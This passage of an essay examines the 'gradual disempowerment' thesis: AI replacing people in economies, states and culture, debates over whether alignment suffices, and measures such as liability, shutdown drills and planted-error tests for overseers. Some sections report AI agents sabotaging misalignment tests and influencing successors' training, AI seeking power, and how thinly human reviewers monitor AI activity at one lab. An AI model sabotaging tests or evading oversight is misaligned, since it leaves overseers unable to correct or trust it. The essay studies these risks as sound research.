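| Competition punishes those who decline to replace people | Observed in some markets; forecast for states |
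| Institutions respond less to people they no longer need | Forecast, by comparison with cases such as oil states |
| Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other | Some links observed; a self-sustaining slide is a forecast |
| People cannot undo the result | Forecast |

The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated much of this in his online essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will make it far easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. For example, a police force might get very good at lowering the number of reported crimes without preventing more crime. As more of society ran this way, people would find it harder to notice the difference or correct it, and humanity would go out "with a whimper". Christiano also described a more sudden failure in which AI systems seek influence for themselves, but that is active loss of control.

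Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which competition leads companies to hand their management to AI one after another, because any that refuse fall behind. The companies come to trade mostly with each other, too fast for people to follow, and eventually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. No single company causes this, since another would take the place of any that dropped out. Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from companies to states and culture.

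### Governments that live on oil

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares a government that got most of its money from AI companies to one funded by oil. It argues that oil-funded states have little incentive to look after their people, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich by world standards. But Saudi citizens cannot vote on who governs them, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose political power than that they would become poor.

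Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This may be because governments with oil money don't need to tax their citizens and so don't need to bargain with them, or because the money pays for police.

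Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that a country may have been autocratic long before it found oil. They followed countries over time, some back to 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only from about 1980. By then many governments had taken control of oil from the foreign companies that used to keep much of the profit. If they are right, the danger comes when a government receives a lot of money without having to collect it from its citizens, and taxes on AI companies could create the same situation.

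Norway is the usual counterexample. It found its first big oil field in 1969, when it was already an established democracy, and it has remained one. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or roughly $350,000 per inhabitant, and elected governments limit how much of it they spend. Venezuela also held competitive elections for four decades while living on oil. Both cases suggest that democratic institutions can survive large oil revenues, at least for a long time. But Norway's oil revenue is a second source of income for a government that still needs its people, who do most of the country's work and pay high taxes on their wages. Its example therefore doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs them.

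Qatar further complicates the argument. Foreigners make up close to nine in ten residents and do nearly all the private-sector work, yet they have few rights. The economy could largely do without citizens' labour, but they get secure public jobs and free health care. Being needed evidently doesn't guarantee good treatment, and people who aren't needed can live very well if their rulers regard them as their own, although in Qatar neither citizens nor foreigners choose the ruler.

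### Soldiers and votes

The timing of some voting reforms suggests that governments also make concessions to people they need as soldiers. In 1918, during a war that had required millions of soldiers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted for Vietnam was old enough to vote.

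States have not always tied the vote to military service. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, and the Soviet Union drafted millions of men but held no free national election until its last years. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites shared power mainly to avoid revolution. This is only partly reassuring, because a government with automated police might have less reason to fear revolution.

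The end of conscription is a more encouraging precedent. As they needed fewer soldiers, Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped to create them, by half a century so far. But both countries still needed these people as workers and taxpayers, so the precedent covers only one of the roles that AI might take over.

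Soldiers also limit a government more directly, because they can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An obedient AI force would have followed the order. Losing soldiers' ability to refuse may be a better reason to worry about automated armies than the history of the vote, since it doesn't depend on how governments reward service.

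### Replacing people, and the pressure to do it

The forecast that AI will replace people in nearly all their roles assumes both that AI will be able to do the work and that people will choose to use it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most respondents expected AI as capable as people within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Even if they are right, employers need not use AI for everything. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, and the law may require a human judge. Even a company that uses AI to write all its films still depends on viewers who choose to watch them, unless it can make its money elsewhere.

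Competition could override some of these preferences. Suppose two delivery companies charge $100 for a job that costs them $90. One replaces its staff with AI, which cuts its cost to $50, and lowers its price to $70. If the other keeps its staff, it can match that price and lose $20 on every job, or charge more and lose customers. Governments face this pressure less directly, but countries compete for investment, and an army that keeps slow human commanders may lose to one that replaces them with AI.

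A law that made both companies keep their drivers would mean that neither was at a disadvantage for doing so. Governments have restrained competition in this way before, as with child labour. They have also done it internationally, through the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which every country in the United Nations eventually agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreement was easier because industry found affordable substitutes, so nobody gave up much by complying.

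The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was less successful. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. A treaty to keep people in their jobs would probably work better than that convention but worse than the ban on refrigerants. Inspectors could check employment figures more easily than they could find hidden laboratories, but a country could gain far more by cheating than it could have from a banned refrigerant. Past treaties show that competition can be restrained, so replacement is not inevitable.

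### Owning the machines, and rights that need no usefulness

If AI did nearly all the work, its owners would receive nearly all the income, and those owners could be ordinary people. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and a country could do the same with shares in AI companies. People would then have money and shareholder votes without jobs.

Most people own few shares now, and experts doubt that the gains from AI will spread by themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in 2026, and 68% expected AI's productivity gains to concentrate in advanced economies or among a small number of private actors (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*).

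Owners can also lose influence while keeping their property. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of Britain's land and dominated its politics. Industry then grew until their land was a small part of a much larger economy, and by 1911 the House of Lords had lost its veto over most laws, though many of these families stayed rich. People who lived on AI dividends could lose influence in the same way, and they would also depend on courts to enforce their claims and on managers (or AI systems) whose work they might not understand.

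Constitutional rights offer protection that doesn't depend on having a job, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because so many of them vote. This is probably the best evidence that institutions can keep responding to people they don't need. However, pensioners have working relatives, and younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to need one. No country has yet supported nearly all of its people this way.

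### What people would lose

The word "disempowerment" covers several different losses. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three:

- **Domination** means that somebody has illegitimate power over other people, and so can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A coach who directs a willing team for its own good does not dominate it.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
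- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Domination can occur without incapacitation or disenfranchisement. A Qatari citizen who lives comfortably on benefits that the ruler could withdraw may be dominated, but is not incapacitated. If one human dictator ran the world through obedient AI, most people would be dominated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still decide civilisation's direction.

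Bales, writing about AI systems that actively seize power, thinks that systems with narrow goals would have little reason to take over civilisation. He says in a footnote that many such systems together might disenfranchise people without aiming to, but he sets this possibility aside. Kulveit and colleagues fear something very similar.

Critics of the thesis can also draw on his analysis. One person can gain power over another only if the other loses something, but a person can gain the capacity to do things without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and the patients recover. AI could likewise gain enormous capacities and leave people better off. People would then become richer in absolute terms and lose power only relative to AI systems and their owners.

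Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000, and the income of ordinary people grows from 60 to 180. They are three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 18%. The smaller share hardly matters for buying medicines or software, which AI might make very cheap. But the supply of land is limited, and if its price rises tenfold along with the economy, a tripled income buys only 30% as much land as before. The relative loss has then become an absolute one, and the same could happen with electricity if data centre operators outbid households for it.

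Political influence also depends partly on relative wealth. Each voter has one vote regardless of wealth, but a campaign donor whose rivals become ten times as rich will probably get fewer meetings with ministers. Someone who cares mainly about comfort could reasonably accept less influence in exchange for it, but this trade would look worse to someone who wants a say in whether the comfort continues.

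### Whether one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in different parts of society to reinforce each other. The strength of this effect makes a large difference. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence, on some imaginary scale, because AI takes their jobs, and that every point lost leads to r further points lost in politics or culture. The total loss is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r),

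as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, people lose 20 points in all. If it is 0.8, they lose 50. At 1 or more, the losses continue until there is nothing left to lose. Nobody has measured r for a real society.

Some of the links are visible. The *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, an online newsletter, describes a $100 million political spending effort by AI interests, apparently meant to scare politicians away from regulation. Here money from AI became political influence, though people decided to spend it for their own ends. The evidence for culture is thinner. Sharma and colleagues studied only individual conversations, which can't show whether a whole society is losing control of its ideas.

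*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible loop in which institutions delegate to AI because people are slower, people lose skills as a result, and that loss makes further delegation harder to resist. Each step is plausible, but the loop can go no faster than people lose their skills, and experienced doctors who worked with AI for months or years mostly kept theirs.

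The main sociological objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, which leaves them describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the sum above, opposition would lower r. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

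This objection is right that the slide isn't automatic. Kulveit and colleagues don't treat it that way either, since they propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence, as Chin and colleagues note. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and it need not favour human control. One of the social mechanisms he lists is attachment, which people can also feel towards AI, as users did when they protested against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o.

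### Whether people could get their influence back

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. They rate human agency from 0 to 1. A society could be rich and populous and still score close to 0. But a low score describes only the society's present state, so showing that disempowerment is permanent requires separate evidence about whether people could regain influence.

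People have often recovered power that seemed lost. In 1980, striking shipyard workers in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to recognise an independent trade union. The government banned it under martial law, but the movement survived and in 1989 won the seats it was allowed to contest. The strikes worked because the state needed the workers. According to the thesis, AI would remove this kind of pressure, so past recoveries are a poor guide to a world in which a general strike would not halt the economy.

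Saving is a less obvious source of pressure. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a formal model in which output depends on ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour" done by machines. Workers' savings help pay for further automation. "Breakaway" is the point at which automation can continue without those savings.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year and must invest 20 of them to keep automating. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, which is 6. Owners earn 40 and save 35%, which is 14. Without the workers' savings, investment would fall 30% short. If automation then raises the owners' income to 60, they save 21, which is enough to fund the automation themselves. Workers could then no longer slow automation by refusing to save.

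In the model, workers could lose this influence even while many of them still had jobs. They would not necessarily be powerless, since a government could still tax the owners or forbid some kinds of automation.

It is hard to know in advance how many such means would remain. Moon and Boudreaux, who developed the coalition model of human agency, advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. An organisation could try that for a week, but a country can hardly shut down its economy to run such a test. The premise that the loss would be irreversible is therefore the least supported of the six. For people alive at the time, it also matters less than it might seem, because even a loss of influence that lasted only 100 years would outlast them.

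### What experts expected in 2026

Several surveys in 2026 covered parts of the thesis, but none tested all of it. In the CFR survey, 75% of respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments by 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI. Respondents also worried that AI companies would capture their regulators. In a survey of 386 technology experts by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 82% said AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and key societal functions within ten years. People could remain in charge even if AI played a larger role, so this result supports the forecast that AI will replace people more than the forecast that people will lose influence.

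*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts in May and June whether more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on a widely used index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040. When the question did not assume rapid progress, the experts expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. In an authoritarian turn, some people would dominate others, and this could happen while the state still needed its workers, so it would not by itself confirm the thesis.

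Over half of the respondents to the IST survey put the risk of losing control of AI and causing a potential catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The question was about loss of control in general, so it also covered AI systems that resist.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the thesis to a wider audience in October 2026. Researchers told the network that people should prepare for gradual disempowerment now, and one called it "a civilization-scale problem". Their comments are judgements about urgency and add no new evidence for the premises.

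David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had gone further in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin. He estimated a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, and argued that it could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals.

Duvenaud's estimate of 74% is difficult to reach through the six premises alone. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. To reach 74%, each would need a 95% chance. His estimate may be higher partly because it covers other routes to disaster. People could also lose a great deal even if not all six premises hold. Someone who gives the first five an 80% chance each, and a 50% chance that people could undo the result, should put the probability of a serious loss of influence at 33% and of a permanent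 one at 16%.

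## Whether aligning AI systems would be enough

None of the six premises requires an AI system to disobey anyone. But critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis doubt that people could lose much influence if their AI systems were well aligned, because those systems would also give them excellent advice. For example, before the benefits agency let 950 caseworkers go, its director could have asked the system what would happen. A well-aligned system would have answered that the agency would soon be unable to manage without it, and might have suggested keeping 300 of the caseworkers. On this view, if people with such advisers still permanently lose control, their systems were not properly aligned.

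### The case for alignment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post by the researcher Tom Davidson, develops this objection. Davidson accepts that most people could lose a lot of influence to those who own or run AI, but he doubts that the process would also disempower the few dozen people who lead the United States, China and the biggest AI companies. He argues that if developers had solved alignment, each of these leaders could consult a truthful, superhuman adviser and learn that the current course would end in disaster. They would have strong selfish reasons to change course, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal.

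Davidson also disputes the economic argument, because people could live on capital instead of wages and have AI systems invest it as skilfully as anyone. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the systems' computers, and governments could tax anything above that.

AI might not stay partly aligned for long either. Developers could use millions of AI systems to research alignment. If those systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they sabotaged the research, that would be active loss of control. Davidson also considers systems that neither help much nor sabotage anything, but thinks people would probably notice.

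He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He had spent only a couple of days on the question and calls his notes very rough, so the figure mainly shows which risks worry him most.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, that even complete technical success would leave people without a plan for keeping control. A commenter on a copy of the essay replies that gradual disempowerment is "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve". Roughly, a corrigible AI system helps people notice and correct its mistakes. Under a demanding definition, such a system would treat the caseworkers' departure as damage to the agency's ability to correct it.

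### Aligned to whom

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, replied in a comment on Davidson's post that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI system does what humanity would want after careful reflection, then alignment would prevent the problem almost by definition. If it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, Kulveit thinks people could still be disempowered. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to aim for the second kind of alignment.

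Institutions make the question harder. A government's AI could serve the state as an institution, in which case Kulveit expects that officials would end up approving whatever it decides and no person would hold real power. Or it could serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, a change other officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asks in reply why officials would not foresee this and change the system's goals, and why an AI system that served the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

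If the benefits agency's goal drifted from paying claims correctly to closing them, an AI system that served the agency as it actually operates would work to close claims. The director could change the goal back, but would first have to notice that it had changed.

Kulveit offers the British monarchy as a precedent. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king now has little say in how the government raises or spends it. Another commenter objected that this was hardly a quiet process, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The precedent does show that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but the objection is fair because the English kings knew they were losing their power.

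Owning AI systems may not give people control of them either. Mowshowitz reads the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the thesis as assuming that people would own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will set up their systems to act without direction because that works better, and that owners who insist on directing theirs will lose to those who don't.

An AI system can also help one person in a way that harms someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in small simulated worlds containing an assistant, the user it helped and a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, without malicious intent. The rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even when the world's layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more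 harm. Percentages from such simple worlds are weak evidence of how often this would happen in offices or countries, but the results suggest that a better choice of objective could protect third parties.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the largest version of this problem as a dilemma. Misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while aligned AGI would give the people who controlled it more power than any technology gives anyone today. Davidson would count the second outcome as concentration of power, but everyone else would still have lost much of their influence.

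### Two firms with perfectly aligned AI

People can also end up with a result that none of them wants even when each has an AI system that serves them perfectly. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that represents only its individual authors' views, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AI. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the recommendations without review, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more.

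To see what happens next, suppose that each firm earns $50 million a year while both have human review. Removing review saves a firm $5 million in salaries but adds $15 million a year in expected losses from faults that reviewers would have caught. A firm that removes review while its rival keeps it also takes $30 million of business from the rival. If both remove it, neither gains business from the other. One firm's yearly profit is then:

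| | Rival keeps review | Rival removes review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | $50 million | $20 million |
| **Firm removes review** | $70 million | $40 million |

A firm earns $20 million more by removing human review of its trades, whatever its rival does. An AI adviser that serves its owner perfectly will truthfully report this, and also that if both firms remove review, each will earn $10 million less than now. Both owners understand the advice and remove review, so they end up poorer and nobody at either firm can check a trade before it happens.

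Both owners got less than they could have had because of the relationship between the firms, not because either adviser was misaligned. Given what the other firm was going to do, neither adviser could have done better for its owner by recommending something else.

A good adviser would also suggest a deal, as Davidson expects. The firms compete every year, so each could promise to keep review for as long as the other does. Suppose a firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Breaking the deal would gain it $20 million in the first year, but once its rival followed, it would lose $10 million in every later year, a total loss worth $90 million today. Both firms should therefore keep their promise.

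The deal is more likely to fail if cheating is hard to detect. If the rival took four years to find out, cheating would pay, because the cheat would gain about $69 million before losing about $66 million. Cheating would also pay if the first firm to remove review drove its rival out of business, because nobody would be left to retaliate. AI companies may be in a similar position. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers expect an early advantage to grow into a durable lead once AI systems help build their successors.

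Davidson raises a further obstacle to deals between countries as an objection to his own view. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it would keep a promise, but the other country would not let in an AI it had not inspected itself. He still thinks coordination would probably be manageable, because governments can regulate companies and few states lead in AI. Firms that wanted to keep human review would likely need such regulation, because a private agreement between rivals to work more slowly could break competition law.

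The example also depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If expected losses without review were only $3 million a year, each firm would earn $52 million after both removed review, and neither would want the reviewers back. The firms would face no dilemma, but they would have given up effective authority over their trading for an extra $2 million a year each.

### Advice that people ignore

Accurate warnings often fail to change a decision. Government lawyers warned that the method behind Australia's Robodebt scheme did not comply with the law, and the government went ahead anyway. A superhuman AI adviser might be more persuasive, but a minister who does not want to hear that a popular scheme is illegal can avoid asking it.

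People also have conflicting wishes. Suppose the benefits agency's director asks the AI to clear a backlog by Friday and to issue some decisions without human review. The AI warns that the agency will get less practice at spotting errors, and the director replies that Friday matters more. If the AI then complies, the agency becomes slightly more dependent on it. If it refuses, or keeps presenting the choice in whatever way will change the director's mind, the agency may get a better result, but the director has less control. Even a perfectly aligned system has to choose between the request and the longer-term interest when they conflict.

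Davidson, trying to make the strongest case that humans could be disempowered even if alignment were solved, adds that customers may prefer AI that flatters them and their politics. Developers might then stop selling blunter models, whose warnings make the developers look bad, and come to believe their own excuses. He found the argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought this outcome unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere too, and because a company could keep an honest model for its own use.

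He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He says people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares letting them make big decisions in a world of superhuman AI to letting a ten-year-old make them. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself. They say the harm depends on whether people come to see reality less accurately or act against their own values. If the agency's AI is fairer and more accurate than its caseworkers, claimants are better off when it decides.

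This is a good argument for delegating, but a much weaker one for delegating irrevocably. The agency can't be certain that its system is aligned, or that next year's version will be. If the agency can take the work back, it gets most of the benefit now and can still recover from a mistake.

### Why willing handover makes later failures worse

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, which excludes voluntary transfers of power. But he points out that voluntary transfers make such behaviour more effective. An AI system can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if it already does most of the security work. Scenarios therefore differ in how much power AI systems seize and how much people have already given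 them. In one extreme case, an AI system that has been given almost no power escapes from a locked-down laboratory. In another, AI systems already run the companies, courts and armies when they start to misbehave.

*Takeover Not Required* predicts something close to the latter. It argues that people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", because each new system brings gains that soon seem normal. Once a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI looks like letting 100 people die every week rather than returning to an acceptable past. MIRI's essay also describes how the US government considered cutting off electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after he died in 1931. Critics warned of lost output and lost lives, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for a minute instead.

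The Pentagon gave up Claude and Anthropic withdrew Fable, so the essay goes too far in claiming that going backwards is never acceptable. But neither case shows whether people would give up a system as important to them as electricity.

When people willingly hand over control to AI systems, an accidental fault can also do more harm. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems would need only a trigger to cause a loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning a fault unrelated to the system's goals. Solving alignment would remove only the misalignment trigger, so people would have to keep preventing or containing malfunctions for as long as the vulnerability lasted. If a serious malfunction had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. Stix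 and colleagues give no probability of their own, and their argument is theoretical.

In the benefits agency example, delegation increased the damage a fault could do. When caseworkers read every draft, one of them might have noticed a faulty update within a day, after the system had processed 20,000 claims. Once the system decided claims alone, the tenancy error went unnoticed for six weeks and 600,000 claims. Even if a fault was equally likely in both periods, one in the later period could have harmed 30 times as many people.

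Delegation could make misalignment more likely. Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research, describe a "misalignment cycle" at companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. A misaligned agent could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment. The successor would be more capable and at least as misaligned. They add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This is active loss of control, but people make it possible by willingly handing over the work.

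### Which danger to work on first

Researchers who put misalignment first usually start with how severe it could be. Uuk and colleagues limited their October 2026 review to power-seeking AI because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that only behaves unpredictably. Their verdict of "weakly plausible" is about the quality of the evidence, not the probability. The 19 studies they reviewed covered models released up to mid-2025, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

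The review did not grade passive routes, so it can't show whether active or passive loss has better evidence behind it. For passive loss, researchers have measured people at a real company reviewing less AI work. This is more realistic than a constructed test of deception, but nobody has observed the permanent loss of control that is supposed to follow. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to demand the same kind of evidence for risks with very different causes. They have active loss in mind, but the advice applies equally well to passive loss, which develops through budgets and staffing.

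The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only active loss of control in its chapter on loss of control. It covers passive loss partly in a chapter on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

Solving alignment first could also make the other problems easier. Carlsmith hopes that safe superintelligent systems would help people coordinate, govern AI and make wise decisions. He accepts that a solution in his sense would not be "enough on its own" if competition continued, but people would have far better help with the problems that remained. Mowshowitz describes alignment as "Phase 1", which humanity has to survive before it faces the problem of staying in control, "Phase 2".

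If AI systems surpass people at almost everything within a few years, misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe before institutions have had time to lose their skills or rewrite their laws. Davidson adds that gradual problems will be easier to understand once they appear, and that people will then have powerful AI to help solve them. He therefore favours leaving most work on them until later.

But fast progress also speeds up delegation, because the better AI becomes, the more an organisation gains by removing the people who still check it. Suppose an AI research project takes nine weeks of work and one week of human review. Removing the review would save 10% of the time. If AI cuts the nine weeks of work to one, review takes up half of the remaining two weeks, and removing it would double the speed of the project.

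Pistillo and colleagues find signs of this pressure at the leading AI companies. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and reported that Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for people. The company's automated monitors flag around 100,000 records of AI activity a week. People read about 50 of these, which is roughly one in a million of all records of AI activity, or fewer. These 50 are more useful than a random sample because they have passed through several filters, but reading them can't reveal what the filters missed.

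The same companies still leave the most important choices to people, including research priorities and whether to release a model. Developers also adopt AI unusually fast, so their figures are a poor guide to how quickly a benefits agency or a court would delegate. But the figures still weaken the claim that passive loss of control must be slow. Mowshowitz similarly argues that "gradual" may mean only a few years in this debate.

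People who wait for the problem to appear also assume that they will recognise it and still be able to respond. By the time the benefits agency's director understood the problem, there might be nobody left who could train new caseworkers.

Developers' safety frameworks, which explain how companies will manage severe risks, seem to cover passive routes to loss of control only in part. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most leading developers test new models for relevant abilities, such as deception and evading oversight. Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's commitment to assess abilities that could help AI "undermine human control". Because these tests examine what a model can do, they would not reveal that a customer had dismissed the people who could take over the model's work.

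The frameworks come closest to addressing passive loss when they cover automated AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, but a threshold for speed does not measure whether people can still follow the research. OpenAI has warned that AI systems that improve themselves could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand", which describes passive loss well. But Pistillo and colleagues found that companies report only voluntarily and sporadically how much of this research they have handed over to AI, and that each company uses its own measures.

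## Which measures could keep human control workable

Organisations that rely on AI can do a good deal to keep control of it, but the right measures depend on how control is failing. Adding reviewers does little for a director who can't shut the system down without stopping essential work. A second supplier might help with that, but it would do little for reviewers who have forgotten how to decide a claim themselves.

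### Making checks worth paying for

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their unchecked AI work does to other people, including rare disasters. Full liability would have given the benefits agency a reason to check every decision when the error rate was 5%, but not after it fell to 0.5%. Liability alone would therefore not bring back routine checking.

Evidence from medical malpractice law suggests that the standard of care matters more than the size of damages. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), found no sign that care got worse in American states that capped damages, but care did seem to improve where courts began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. A rule stating how much checking a careful agency does might therefore work better than larger damages, which are a particularly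 weak deterrent for a public agency because taxpayers fund them.

Insurers could make checking a condition of cover, and they would see errors from many customers at once. But insurance works best when customers have losses at different times, and one faulty model can harm every customer in the same week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies.

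Cheaper checks would help even where liability doesn't. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification tools and records of correct answers as public goods. Suppose experts charge $400,000 to agree on the right reading of 10,000 tenancy agreements. Fifty agencies could pay $8,000 each and test every software update against the collection before using it. These tests would have exposed the tenancy error before it reached a claimant, provided the collection included that type of agreement. Vendors might train their systems on the collection, so its keepers would have to keep some agreements secret and replace them regularly.

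An agency can also require work in a form that is quick to check. If the system had to highlight the clause each award is based on, a check might cost $1.50 in reviewer time instead of $8. Checking all 20,000 decisions would then cost $30,000 a day and prevent $36,000 of harm, as long as reviewers still caught 60% of errors. But the system won't highlight a clause it has overlooked, and a reviewer who reads only the highlights will miss it too. If the detection rate fell below 50%, the checks would again cost more than the harm they prevent.

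### Practising a shutdown

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should be legally required to maintain a minimum service while their AI is off. The minimum could be far below normal service, for example enough to sort patients by urgency or authorise payments. American rules for these sectors cover emergencies and recovery, but Perez finds none that requires an organisation to be able to work without AI.

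Planning for a minimum service can make a shutdown much cheaper. Suppose 8% of benefit claims are urgent because the claimant has no food or is about to lose a home. That is 1,600 claims a day, exactly what 100 caseworkers can decide by hand. If an urgent claim costs $20 for each day it waits and any other claim costs $1.50, the average is still about $3, as in the earlier example. Deciding the urgent claims first cuts the cost of a ten-day shutdown from about $3 million to $1.5 million. The director could then justify switching the system off for a fault that causes 250 errors a day, instead of needing 500. The agency would need a way to identify urgent claims without the AI, but a few questions on the application form might be enough.

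Sienicki and Sienicki also recommend that organisations have fallback systems and test switching to them. The agency could turn the AI off for one day for a tenth of its claims, time how long staff take to start, and count their decisions and errors. It would have to use only a tenth of its caseworkers as well. If all 100 worked on the 2,000 claims, they would decide 1,600, and the agency would report that it could maintain 80% of its service. With ten caseworkers, the figure would be 8%, the same as in a full shutdown. At $3 for each delayed claim, the test would cost about $5,500. A one-day test can't show how staff would cope in the second week of a shutdown, and staff who know the date will do better than they would in an emergency.

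British banks already have to do something similar. By March 2025 they had to be able to keep disruption to each important service within a limit set in advance, even in a severe event. It is too early to say whether this has shortened outages.

A second supplier could take over in other emergencies, such as the first supplier's bankruptcy or a fault in its model. The agency could keep the second supplier ready by sending it 1% of claims, which would cost $200 a day at $1 a decision, plus any fee for staying on call. A second supplier doesn't help if the agency has to give up AI altogether, or if both systems misread the same agreements.

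### Testing overseers with planted errors

Airports have long tested their security officers with fake threats. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices. This gives officers frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real bombs are rare.

The fakes also make targets less rare, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Without the fakes, a reviewer at the benefits agency who checks eight decisions a day sees a wrong one about once every 25 working days.

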